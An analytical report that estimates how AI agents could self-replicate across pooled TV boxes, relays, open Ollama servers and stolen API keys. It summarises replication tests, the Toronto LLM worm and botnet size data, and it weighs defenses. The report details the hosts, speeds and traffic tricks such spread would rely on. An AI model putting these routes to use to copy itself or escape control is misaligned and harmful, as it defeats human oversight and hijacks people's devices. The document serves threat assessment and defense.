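| Test | What set the model up | Model that ran on the devices | Devices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one model | The researchers | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 TV boxes with 4 GB each | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.1-8B | 9 types of hardware | Worked on 8 of 9 |
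| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2, on an outside server | Llama3.1-8B | 8 emulated Android devices | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

Only the TV box test shows what cheap hardware can run, and no agent had to find the boxes, break into them or install anything on them. The other two tests measured how well agents can set up a model. In both, the agent installed a different model from the one directing it, so neither test showed a model copying itself.

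### How devices share a model

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all. They used them to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active. They quantised the model and split it into pieces called shards, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). The model's weights take up 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is less than 0.9 GB per box if divided evenly.

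A language model is a stack of layers, and the usual way to split it across machines is to give each one a few consecutive layers. *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes this method with TV boxes. Each box does the calculations for its own layers and passes the result to the next box.

Every token has to go through all the boxes, because each layer works on the output of the layer before it. The first box can't start on the next token until the last box has produced the current one, so for a single agent, one box works while the other 14 wait. Adding boxes gives the group more memory but doesn't make it faster.

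At 0.39 tokens per second, each token takes about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. Writing 100,000 tokens takes about three days. This speed is below even the looser limit of 1 token per second, so an estimate should count such groups separately from the other hosts.

Slow processors probably cause most of the delay. Each box passes only a few thousand numbers, or roughly 10 KB, to the next, which takes less than a millisecond at 100 Mbit/s. If the boxes were in different homes, each handover might take 30 milliseconds. That would add 0.45 seconds per token and lower the speed only slightly, to about 0.33 tokens per second.

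The same delays would slow fast machines much more. Fifteen gaming PCs in different homes could write at most about 2 tokens per second, even if their calculations took no time. Long inputs also slow any group spread over home connections. A text of 20,000 tokens produces about 200 MB of data at each handover, which takes 80 seconds to send at an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s.

A group of boxes can use its idle time to serve several agents at once, with each box working on a different agent's token. Total output would rise, but each agent would still get at most 0.39 tokens per second.

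Gemma4-26B-A4B suits this method because it uses few of its parameters for each token. The next table roughly estimates how long other models would take by scaling the measured time by their number of active parameters. It assumes each box has 2 GB free.

| Model | Active parameters | TV boxes needed | Time per token | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | About 4 billion | 15 in the test | 2.6 seconds (measured) | 3 days |
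| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 11 | 17 seconds | 20 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | About 190 | 26 seconds | 30 days |

Pooling TV boxes can therefore make up for a shortage of memory, but it is practical only for sparse models. The GLM-5.2 figure is optimistic because it leaves out the extra handovers between 190 boxes.

### Pools of faster machines

Petals, a project that began in 2022, lets volunteers combine their graphics cards over the internet. Its developers reported about 1 token per second with BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, and later up to 6 tokens per second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. BLOOM ran more than twice as fast as Gemma4-26B-A4B, even though it uses about 44 times as many parameters per token. Each graphics card can hold many layers, so a token passes through only a few machines, and each one finishes its part quickly.

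Exo Labs' software usually joins a few powerful computers in one place. When it joined a DGX Spark and a Mac Studio, the pair ran faster because each machine did the work it was best at. The TV boxes were all alike, so they could not gain speed this way.

Some programs split each layer of the model between machines so the machines can work at the same time. The machines must exchange results at every layer, which can mean a hundred or more exchanges per token. Splitting layers this way can speed up the model when a fast cable connects the machines. Between homes, a hundred exchanges at 0.03 seconds each would add 3 seconds to every token.

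These results suggest that a few strong machines on a fast network can share a model at a useful speed, though many of them could run a smaller one alone. Pooling is slowest on the cheap devices that depend on it.

### When a device drops out

If one box goes offline, the group can't generate another token until a different device has that box's layers. The group also has to rebuild the lost box's share of the context memory. In Petals, the machine that made the request keeps a record of what it sent to each of the others, and resends to the replacement what it had sent to the lost box.

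*Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (2026) describes a way to repair a model split across a group of small devices. It keeps the original division, leaves the surviving parts where they are and sends copies of the missing part to other devices as partial software updates. A planning program chooses devices that keep the delay low, given their memory and how they can communicate. The method builds on research into small neural networks for very simple devices. Replacing one TV box would mean sending almost 0.9 GB of weights, which takes about 6 minutes at 20 Mbit/s.

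Large groups of boxes often fail. If each of 15 boxes is online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online only 46 percent of the time. With two copies of each part on separate boxes, at least one copy of every part is online 96 percent of the time, but this takes 30 boxes, so a given supply of boxes can support only half as many agents.

Interruptions matter more when the work is slow. If each box drops out once a month on average, a group of 15 loses one every two days, so a three-day task would usually be interrupted at least once. A group of 190 boxes running GLM-5.2 would lose about six a day.

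Zhou and Freeman note that a replicator on such devices would have no central point to shut off. This is true of the population as a whole, and it is the main reason to take slow hosts seriously. Each copy, however, is more fragile than one on a single PC, because a defender who removes any one of its devices stops it until it finds a replacement.

### Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware

An agent that spreads across small devices has to install inference software on many kinds of hardware, each with its own software versions and errors. In the second test, Qwen3.5-9B got Llama3.1-8B running on 8 of 9 hardware types. According to 爱范儿, the hardware ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small computer for hobbyists and robots, to a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090. The test therefore measures how well the agent adapts to different hardware, not whether a typical IoT device can hold the model.

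The success rate rose when the researchers let each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B inherit the code, software environment and short notes that the previous one had left. The first generation succeeded in about 45 percent of attempts, and after six generations the rate was between 61 and 84 percent. An agent that has spread for some time might therefore be better at installing itself than a single test of a new one would suggest.

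Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B didn't measurably improve when the researchers let it consult a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. 爱范儿 explains that the small model often couldn't identify what to ask.

Qwen3.5-9B can therefore do one of the harder steps of replication on most hardware, but that is still some way from doing all the steps in order.

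### The eight-device test

In the third test, the agent had to move from one device to the next across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, chose each action and moved the files, while the devices ran Llama3.1-8B (林, 2026, *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*). Once a device passed a check, the test system started an agent there to continue the work.

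GLM-5.2 got the model running on all eight devices in 4 of 5 trials. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. In the published results, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-Coder-Next set up no working devices. Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*) reports that only GLM-5.2 spread from start to finish, but Zhou and Freeman say stronger models can do it too.

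The researchers also gave each target a debugging interface that required no login, so the test is weak evidence of how often an agent could get into real devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that the tests left out some security steps. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound for this reason. The setup is somewhat realistic, though, since 林 cites a security company's finding that some Android TV boxes leave the factory with this interface switched on.

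Memory is another difference between the test and real TV boxes. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama3.1-8B takes up 4 GB, so a box with 4 GB of memory in total could not hold the model by itself. GLM-5.2, the model that made the decisions, is far too large for any such device. A full replicator would need a single model that is small enough for the devices and good enough to direct the spread. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

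### How long each copy would take

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on IoT devices to have a doubling time of days. They estimated the time per setup from the speed of real TV boxes and the amount of work the setup tasks required. Red Code gives these estimates as 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model could write 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours.

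Sending the weights would take much less time, about an hour and a half for all 13 GB of Gemma4-26B-A4B at 20 Mbit/s. A faster internet connection would therefore speed up the spread much less than it would between gaming PCs, while a model that needed fewer tokens would speed it up a lot.

If every setup succeeded and each copy immediately started on another, one copy would become about 1,000 after ten doublings. That would take 12 to 21 days at the speeds estimated for Qwen3.5-9B and 30 to 63 days at those for Gemma4-26B-A4B. But each new pooled copy needs a group of new boxes before it can start work. An agent could probably reuse the steps that worked on the first box for other boxes of the same model, but different boxes would take longer.

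Slow copying gives defenders time. 林 describes a trial with 220 internet customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. When the provider restricted customers' connections and told them how to clean their devices, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days. An email alone made no observable difference. According to 爱范儿, 74 percent of infections disappeared without notification.

If infections disappear at a steady rate, a loss of 92 percent in 14 days means the average infection lasts about five and a half days. In that time, a copy that needs 28 to 51 hours per setup could make 2.6 to 4.7 others, so the population would still grow. At 71 to 150 hours per setup, it would make 0.9 to 1.9, which is close to the point where the population stops growing.

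This comparison assumes that providers find every infected customer and that every setup succeeds. Both assumptions are wrong, and the errors work in opposite directions. Mirai also disappears when the owner restarts the device, while an agent could save its weights in storage and start again. But an agent may be easier to detect. Zhou and Freeman suggest that providers look for large transfers between devices that don't normally communicate. A pooled model also sends messages between its boxes for every token, so it produces unusual traffic for as long as it runs.

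### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. 爱范儿 puts that rate at 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability.

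The lag Epoch AI measured suggests that small models will match Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as good as GLM-5.2 at short cyber tasks, at a similar date. But both forecasts rely mainly on general tests, and 林 stresses that the index is only a proxy for the ability to replicate. Small models might score as well as GLM-5.2 but still fail more often at tasks with many steps.

The forecast also covers only a model's ability. A model that passed the eight-device test on a fast server would still generate less than half a token per second on 15 TV boxes. It would take days to do work that GLM-5.2 did on a server, and interruptions would give it more chances to fail.

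Bonifacic (2026) argues in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, an Engadget feature, that the threat is less novel than it seems. The weaknesses of IoT devices are indeed old, and ordinary malware already spreads through them much faster than an agent could. According to the Ars Technica report, the challenges the experiment revealed temper its findings.

An attacker has to prepare an ordinary worm for each kind of device, but Qwen3.5-9B worked out the setup on most of the hardware by itself. This new ability to adapt could widen the range of devices an attacker can use. It matters less for devices that are all alike, such as a popular TV box, because one short program can handle them all.

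### Small devices in the estimate

The next table gives the counts for small devices. We assume that 10 percent (range 5 to 20 percent) of smart TVs and TV boxes have 4 GB of memory, or about 160 million devices.

| Hosts | Speed | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets that can hold a 9-billion-parameter model | At least 1 token per second | 330 million | 740 million | 1.3 billion | Assumed |
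| Groups of 15 TVs or TV boxes that can share Gemma4-26B-A4B | About 0.4 tokens per second | 5 million | 11 million | 21 million | Speed measured, count assumed |

The second row assumes that every device with 4 GB could join a group. In practice, an agent would have to find 15 suitable devices that can communicate with each other, and home routers normally block unsolicited incoming connections.

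The eleven million groups have very little computing power, although they outnumber the 3.6 million AI servers. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that took over more than two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Two million boxes make about 133,000 groups, which could together write 52,000 tokens per second if each group served one agent. About 31 RTX 5090 gaming cards could do the same at the rate Knoop and Holtmann measured for large batches.

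By the same measure, all 160 million devices together would have the computing power of about 3,200 H100s, or 400 servers with eight GPUs each. A defender trying to remove every copy would face millions of groups of devices in people's homes, but an estimate of how much work the agents could do should count the devices as a few hundred servers.

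## Using machines that cannot hold a model

A security camera or home router can't hold a useful model, but it can still do an agent's work if the model runs elsewhere. As a relay host, it runs only the harness, which gets each action from the model over the network and carries it out.

A light harness needs only megabytes of memory, so most routers, cameras, TVs and TV boxes could run one. About 4.3 billion of these devices are in use, by the earlier estimate. A harness also sends little data. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, a task with 150 steps and an average context of 46,000 tokens sends about 28 MB, even if the harness resends the whole context at every step. That takes 11 seconds at 20 Mbit/s, while copying the weights of Qwen3.6-27B takes an hour and a half.

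The model that answers a relay's requests could run on a hijacked machine with a GPU, on a server whose owner left it open to the internet, or on a company's servers, reached with a customer's stolen password.

### The Toronto worm

The fullest test of relays so far used a worm that Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described in June 2026. They built a virtual company network of 33 machines, isolated from the internet. It contained Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simulated devices such as a camera and a printer, each with at least one planted weakness. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm inside the network and left it alone for seven days.

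On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies, for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of 7. The paper reports that the worm took over 73.8 percent of the network, which news reports rounded to nearly three quarters. However, 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.

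The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but other copies kept trying the machines where attempts had failed. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published descriptions of these flaws, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on those machines. A worm of this kind could therefore keep finding new hosts as new flaws are published, while Conficker at first depended on a single flaw.

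Five of the 33 machines represented GPU servers, which were meant to run the model for copies on the other 28. But in the 15 main runs, these five machines had no physical GPUs. A shared pool of 30 cards outside the network (20 RTX PRO 6000s with 96 GB of memory each and 10 A100s) answered all the requests. The main runs are therefore good evidence that relays can spread through a weak network, but they don't show a worm finding its own computing power as it spreads.

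Guan and colleagues tested that step separately on machines with real GPUs and gave the agent the administrator passwords at the start. The agent set up a working model in 22 of 32 attempts. On the same machines, it installed an ordinary copy, which gets its answers from elsewhere, in 30 of 32. So a model host is harder to create than a relay, even when the agent doesn't have to break in.

The researchers withheld the model's name to make the worm harder to imitate, saying only that it is an open-weight model from 2025, quantised to fit on one 80 GB card. No gaming card has that much memory, so this worm's model hosts would have to be AI servers or expensive workstations. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. Their estimate is probably too high, because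 Nvidia's data-center revenue also includes networking equipment. Epoch AI counted 9.5 million of Nvidia's main AI chips through October 2025.

The pool gives a rough measure of how many relays one card can serve. With the model loaded, each RTX PRO 6000 had room for about six requests at a time and each A100 for about three. That made 150 request slots in total, or 10 for each of the 15 runs. By the end of an average run, about 20 copies were sharing those 10 slots, or about 10 copies per card across all the runs.

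### A network built to be weak

Guan and colleagues designed the network to test the worm's reasoning, so they left out most of what would slow it down. Every machine had a weakness, so the worm didn't have to search for rare weak targets among well-protected ones. Every machine could also reach every other, and the network had no antivirus software, firewall or monitoring. But the researchers gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

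The share of machines with a GPU was also unrealistically high. Five of the 33 machines had one, or 15 percent, while fewer than 5 percent of the world's servers have AI chips. A real office with 33 machines would probably have none with 80 GB of GPU memory. Copies of the worm there would have to send their requests over the internet, and the company's firewall could block or record them.

According to the paper, the worm has no single point of failure because copies can switch to another GPU machine if one disappears. The main runs didn't test this. In those runs, each copy passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which was the only one that contacted the pool. Shutting down that machine would have cut every copy off from the pool.

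Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the result is. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said it was more important than Anthropic's Mythos because it showed that even small open-weight models can now find and exploit many kinds of flaws (Goldman, 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, was more cautious, saying that real companies have monitoring, login barriers and other obstacles that could change the outcome dramatically (Goldman, 2026).

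O'Reilly also pointed out that such worms have to move large model files, which defenders could notice, though less easily as models shrink. Relays weaken this defense. If 5 of 33 machines run the model, only those 5 need the large file. The other 28 exchange small amounts of text with them, which is harder to tell from normal traffic.

### Model servers left open to the internet

An agent might not need to hijack a GPU machine, because some owners let anyone use theirs. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and it doesn't require a password.

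Counts of open Ollama servers vary by a factor of more than 20:

| Count | Open Ollama servers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, early scan | 10,600 | About 1,500 answered a test prompt |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 | All servers seen at any time in 293 days |
| The same study | 23,000 | Servers that kept reappearing |
| The same study | 5,000 | Capable servers, online 87 percent of the time on average |
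| Rapid7, November 10, 2026 | 7,675 | One scan |

The first figure comes from *Ollama Drama* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. The next three come from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys. The last comes from the security company Rapid7, whose scan Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

The widely quoted 175,000 is the least useful of these numbers for an estimate. More than a third of those servers appeared in only one observation. Many were on home connections, where a machine's address can change, so the total may count some machines several times, as the early counts of Conficker did. An agent needs servers that are online now and will still be online tomorrow, so 5,000 to 23,000 is a better range. The two studies probably used different criteria, so Rapid7's lower figure doesn't prove that owners have since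 closed their servers.

Most of these servers also run small models. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, followed closely by smaller ones, and that 72 percent of the model files used 4-bit formats. The smallest models known to have copied themselves to a weak target have 27 to 35 billion parameters. But outsiders can load a different model onto an open Ollama server, so its memory matters more than the models it lists. The lists are also unreliable. Cornelißen reports 1,190 servers that list models under names such as GPT-4o, although OpenAI has never released that model's weights. These are probably small models under false names.

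Censys counted 267,915 servers with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). Most of these servers don't offer a model. The largest group, 113,926 servers, runs n8n, a program that links AI models to other services.

People already use open model servers to power attack tools. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found an attacker whose tool got its answers from someone else's Ollama server. The attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw, and the server had no usage limit or bill, unlike a paid account. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who powered agents with decoy model servers that researchers had set up, between March and May 2026. Two of the agents were automated hacking tools, and the third was helping to reverse-engineer web software.

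Such use is still a small part of the traffic. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) reports that 14 decoy servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6 percent of the addresses asked a model to write anything, and about three quarters of the requests only checked which models and software versions were there. Still, the first malicious request arrived within five hours, so an agent that found a good open server would probably have to share it.

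An agent that relies on strangers' servers also takes risks that a self-sufficient one avoids. Its harness has to send the model its whole context, including its instructions and any passwords it has found, and if the server is a decoy, the defenders record all of it. Whoever controls the server can change the model's answers. Lenhard saw visitors try to replace the model on a decoy with their own, which would have let them choose the actions of any agent connected to it.

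### Stolen accounts

A stolen account gives a relay access to the strongest models, whose developers don't release the weights. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, which works like a long password. With a stolen key, a $55 TV box could act on the decisions of a model that no gaming PC could hold. A relay can therefore use a far more capable model than a self-sufficient host of any size can.

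Attackers often steal API keys. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list several recent breaches, including two at the software companies Railway and OpenCode in which attackers obtained users' keys. On the decoys that Lenhard describes, 7.5 percent of requests were searches for files that often contain keys and other secrets. Lenhard describes a market that resells access to American models at steep discounts, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. A similar market apparently sells access to hijacked servers. The security blog HackingPassion puts the discount in that market at 50 percent, but it is a weak source, since it wrongly says that Ollama is open by default.

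No public count shows how many working keys are in criminal hands. Two figures suggest where they could come from:

- n8n servers store the passwords and keys for the services they connect. Censys could read the software version on 89 percent of the exposed ones, and 76 percent of those had at least one critical flaw (Hinton). That makes about 77,000 servers. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that an attacker could get in, and many of these servers may hold no key to an AI service.
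- In Rapid7's scan, 79 percent of the open Ollama servers, or about 6,100, listed a model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account through the server. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so the number of signed-in servers is unknown (Cornelißen).

A stolen account is the easiest source of inference to cut off, because cancelling the key stops every relay that depends on it within seconds. The company behind the model can also refuse harmful requests, and the owner may notice the bill. Each task uses nearly 7 million tokens, so even a few hundred busy relays would stand out on most accounts. A thief with many keys could spread the requests across them, but this would use up the keys faster.

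Guan and colleagues kept API keys out of their experiment to show that a worm could work without them. They expect that a future worm could use stolen keys as well as hijacked GPUs. Such a worm might use a strong model whenever a key still worked and keep a weak model of its own in reserve.

### Models already on the machine

Some machines already have a model installed, so malware on them needs to bring only a harness. The Dreadnode prototype of 2025 used the small model that comes with some Windows PCs. Ollama accepts requests from its own computer without a password, so malware already running there can use the owner's models even if the server isn't open to the internet. The scans found only open servers, so they undercount the machines with usable models, and nobody has published the total.

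When a machine already has a model installed, the most conspicuous file transfer is unnecessary. This doesn't increase the number of self-sufficient hosts, but it makes some of them much quicker to take over.

The installed model also limits what the agent can do, unless the agent downloads a better one. A small model built into a PC can probably handle only simple tool tasks, the lowest of the three bars. Ollama servers on home and telecom networks tended to have more models than others, but were less often running one when scanned (SentinelLABS). Their owners seem to collect models and use them occasionally, which leaves the hardware free for much of the day. Guan and colleagues expect the supply to grow as more consumer devices become able to run models.

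### How many relays one model host can serve

The number of relays that a model host can support depends on how much the host can write and how much each relay needs:

relays per model host = tokens per second the host writes ÷ tokens per second each relay needs on average

Suppose an H100 runs Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits for eight agents with 100,000 tokens of context each. To write one token for every agent, it has to read the weights and all eight contexts, about 66 GB. Its memory bandwidth allows up to 50 such reads a second. If it reaches 40 percent of that limit, it writes 20 tokens per second for each agent, or 160 in total.

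A relay that completes one task a day, using 30,000 output tokens, needs an average of only 0.35 output tokens per second. At that rate, one H100 could serve about 460 relays if they took turns.

Memory lowers that number, because a relay's context takes up space on the GPU even while the relay waits for a download or a command to finish. The long programming tasks in Kim's study took about 50 minutes each. If every relay occupies one of the eight places for 50 minutes, the H100 can handle about 230 tasks a day.

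| Model host | Tokens per second in total | Agents in memory at once | Relays by writing speed | Relays by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pooled TV boxes | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | – |
| One RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 28 | 1 | 80 | 29 |
| One H100 (80 GB) | 160 | 8 | 460 | 230 |

The table assumes one task per relay per day, and the lower of the two figures in each row is the one to use. The RTX 3090's speed is assumed to be 60 percent of its limit. If each relay did one task a week, every figure would be seven times as high. If the relays worked around the clock, the H100 could serve only about eight of them, or somewhat more if they spent much of their time waiting. The Toronto worm's ten copies per card are close to this round-the-clock figure.

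The host could also clear a waiting relay's context from memory and process it again when the relay returns. But over a whole task, the host could have to read 6.9 million tokens. At the reading speed that Qiu and colleagues measured on an RTX 5080, this would take 56 minutes, longer than the task itself.

These ratios limit how many devices could work as relays. About 4,350 of SentinelLABS's 5,000 capable Ollama servers are online at any moment. If each were as powerful as an RTX 3090 and did nothing for its owner, together they could serve about 125,000 relays, a small fraction of the billions of devices that could run a harness. A botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, would need about 8,700 H100s to give each device one task a day. Renting them at the median price in November 2026 would cost about $25 million a month.

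An attacker could manage with much less if the devices were alike. A model could work out once how to use a certain type of TV box, then send the same short program to every box of that type, as ordinary botnets do. The ratio matters when each device needs separate decisions, for example because each is on a different company's network.

### Cutting relays off

Model hosts are better targets for defenders than relays, and there are far fewer of them. Shutting down one H100 in this example stops the work of about 230 relays. A model host also has records or live connections that reveal the addresses of the machines it serves, unless requests pass through other relays first.

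The relays stay infected, however, and their harness can wait and try another model host, key or open server. In the design of Guan and colleagues, surviving copies can also reinfect cleaned machines. Removing only the model hosts therefore delays the agent only until the relays find a replacement.

Relays and model hosts can also together sustain an outbreak that neither could sustain alone. In Matsuoka's example with two kinds of AI agent, each infected agent infects fewer than one other of its own kind on average, so an outbreak within either kind alone would die out. When the two kinds also infect each other, total infections grow by a factor of 1.092 per generation. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces the factor to 0.381.

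The same arithmetic applies to relays, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an average relay leads to 0.8 new relays and 0.02 new model hosts before defenders remove it, and an average model host leads to 10 new relays and 0.5 new model hosts. If neither group led to new members of the other, both would shrink. Together they grow by a factor of 1.12 per generation. If defenders halved the number of new relays per model host, from 10 to 5, the factor would fall to 1 and the outbreak would stop growing, without defenders cleaning any more cameras or routers.

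## Estimating the size of the host pool

Most of the machines that could run an agent never will, because an intruder can't get into them, loses them again or finds them switched off. The host pool is what remains:

machines running at one time = installed base × share that fits × share fast enough × share compromised × share kept × share online

The counts of PCs, Macs and servers already combine the first three factors. The share compromised is the fraction of those machines that an intruder gets into over a period, here a year. The share kept is the fraction of compromised machines that the intruder still controls at the time of the count, and the share online is the fraction of those that are switched on and connected.

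About 150 million PCs and Macs can run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at a useful speed. If an intruder broke into 1 percent of them and kept access to 30 percent of those, defenders would have to clean 450,000 machines. If 30 percent of those machines were switched on, 135,000 would be running the model.

Multiplying averages works only if the factors are unrelated. A PC that nobody updates is easier to break into and less likely to be cleaned, so the true number could be higher than the product. But powerful PCs tend to be newer and better patched than average, which pushes the number down.

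### Peak counts, cumulative counts and addresses

Past botnets (networks of hijacked machines) provide the best evidence for the last three factors, but their published sizes are counted in different ways. A peak count is the largest number of machines infected at one time, while a cumulative count also includes machines the botnet has since lost. Many published totals count internet addresses, which can greatly outnumber the machines.

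Measurements of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, vary with whether they count addresses or devices, and over what period. In December 2025, the Chinese security laboratory XLab took over one of the internet domains that controlled the botnet. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that infected devices contacted the domain from 1.36 million IP addresses on December 3, 1.83 million on December 4 and 1.5 million on December 5. Those three days produced about 2.7 million different addresses, and the running total of addresses passed 3.66 million. XLab concluded only that more than 1.8 million devices were infected. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* later reported about 12 million addresses in a week for an estimated 2 million devices, or about six addresses per device.

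The gap between the number of addresses and the number of infected machines grows with the length of the counting period. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied Conficker infections using servers that defenders had set up to receive the worm's calls for instructions. The servers recorded 223 million addresses in 2009 and 120 million in 2013, but the researchers estimated that nearly a million machines were infected in 2014. They used hourly counts, which give machines little time to change addresses but miss those that are switched off.

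A count of IP addresses can also be lower than the number of infected machines, because several PCs in a home or office can share one address. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* covers StealC, a program that steals passwords from Windows PCs. Between July 2025 and June 2026, StealC took data from 384,781 machines, identified by their hardware, at 364,057 addresses.

Companies that investigate the same botnet can disagree widely about its size. BadBox 2.0 infected TV boxes and similar Android devices, often before their owners bought them. The security company HUMAN counted more than 1 million infected devices, according to PC Gamer, while Google put the number at over 10 million. For NetNut, a network that sells access to people's home internet connections, Google gave only a minimum of 2 million devices and called estimating the size of such networks "extremely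 challenging".

| Botnet | Machines | Infected at one time | Other published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Windows PCs | Under 4 million (January 2009) | 223 million addresses in 2009 |
| Sality | Windows PCs | Up to 1 million at its peak | 11 million addresses in 23 years |
| Mirai | Routers, cameras, recorders | About 600,000 at its peak | – |
| Raptor Train | Routers, cameras, storage devices | Over 60,000 at its peak | Over 200,000 devices since then |
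| Kimwolf | Mostly TV boxes | About 2 million | 12 million addresses in a week |
| XCPE | Mostly TV boxes | – | Over 1.3 million devices |
| BadBox 2.0 | TV boxes and other Android devices | – | Over 1 million or over 10 million devices |
| Unnamed Dutch-hosted botnet | Computers, phones, tablets | – | Over 17 million devices |

The Sality figures come from CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*, and the Raptor Train figures come from the network company Lumen. The largest total is for a botnet that Dutch authorities shut down in May 2026 (Ars Technica, *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled*, 2026).

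### The share an intruder can compromise

Conficker infected fewer than 4 million PCs in January 2009, less than 0.4 percent of the total if about 1 billion were in use. Sality's peak of 1 million was roughly 0.1 percent. The Dutch-hosted botnet controlled computers, smartphones and tablets, according to TechNadu's *Massive 17-Million Device Botnet in the Netherlands Dismantled* (2026). About 7.7 billion such devices are in use, so the botnet's 17 million made up only 0.2 percent, even if all were active at once.

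These percentages describe machines held at one time, so they already reflect the share kept. Treating Conficker's 0.4 percent as the share compromised and then multiplying it by the share kept would subtract the lost machines twice.

The StealC data come closer to measuring the share of PCs that are compromised. The infections they record in just under a year amount to 0.03 percent of all non-Mac PCs. StealC is only one of many malware families that infect PCs, so the total infection rate is far higher.

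Counting machines with a known flaw would give a much higher number than counting infected ones. Asghari and colleagues note that a third of all machines still lacked the patch against Conficker in January 2009. With 1 billion PCs in use, that was over 80 times as many as the worm had infected. To be vulnerable, a machine also had to be online with certain network ports open and no firewall blocking them.

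Firewalls and home routers still block most direct connections from outside. Most PCs infected with Sality were behind a firewall or router, according to *Peer Pressure* (2026) by CrowdStrike, which helped disrupt the botnet. They were infected anyway, through shared folders, removable drives and downloaded files. A router therefore reduces the share of machines an intruder can reach, but not to zero.

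The central estimate assumes that an intruder compromises 1 percent of suitable PCs and Macs in a year, with a range of 0.1 to 3 percent. If the intruder keeps 30 percent of those machines, it holds 0.3 percent of the suitable total, a little below Conficker's share. To reach the high value, an agent would have to do several times better than any PC botnet in the table. This is possible because the Toronto worm could exploit newly published flaws by reading about them, but nobody has shown that ability outside a laboratory.

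For ordinary servers, the estimate uses the same percentages and one extra factor, because an intruder often gets only a small virtual machine. For AI servers, it assumes 0.1 percent, with a range of 0.01 to 1 percent, because most belong to large companies with professional security staff and many are on private networks.

Some small devices are compromised before they are sold. XCPE came installed on TV boxes from the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong, which sold other criminals access to the boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). An operator with money could therefore buy access to many relay hosts at once. The November 2026 takedown of XCPE was also expected to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, because the same groups spread their software in several ways.

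### How long an intruder keeps a machine

The number of machines held depends on how fast the intruder gains them and how long each one lasts:

machines held = machines compromised per day × average days kept

Maintaining a pool of 45,000 gaming PCs and Macs would require adding 1,500 machines a day if each lasted an average of 30 days, or 4,500 a day if each lasted 10.

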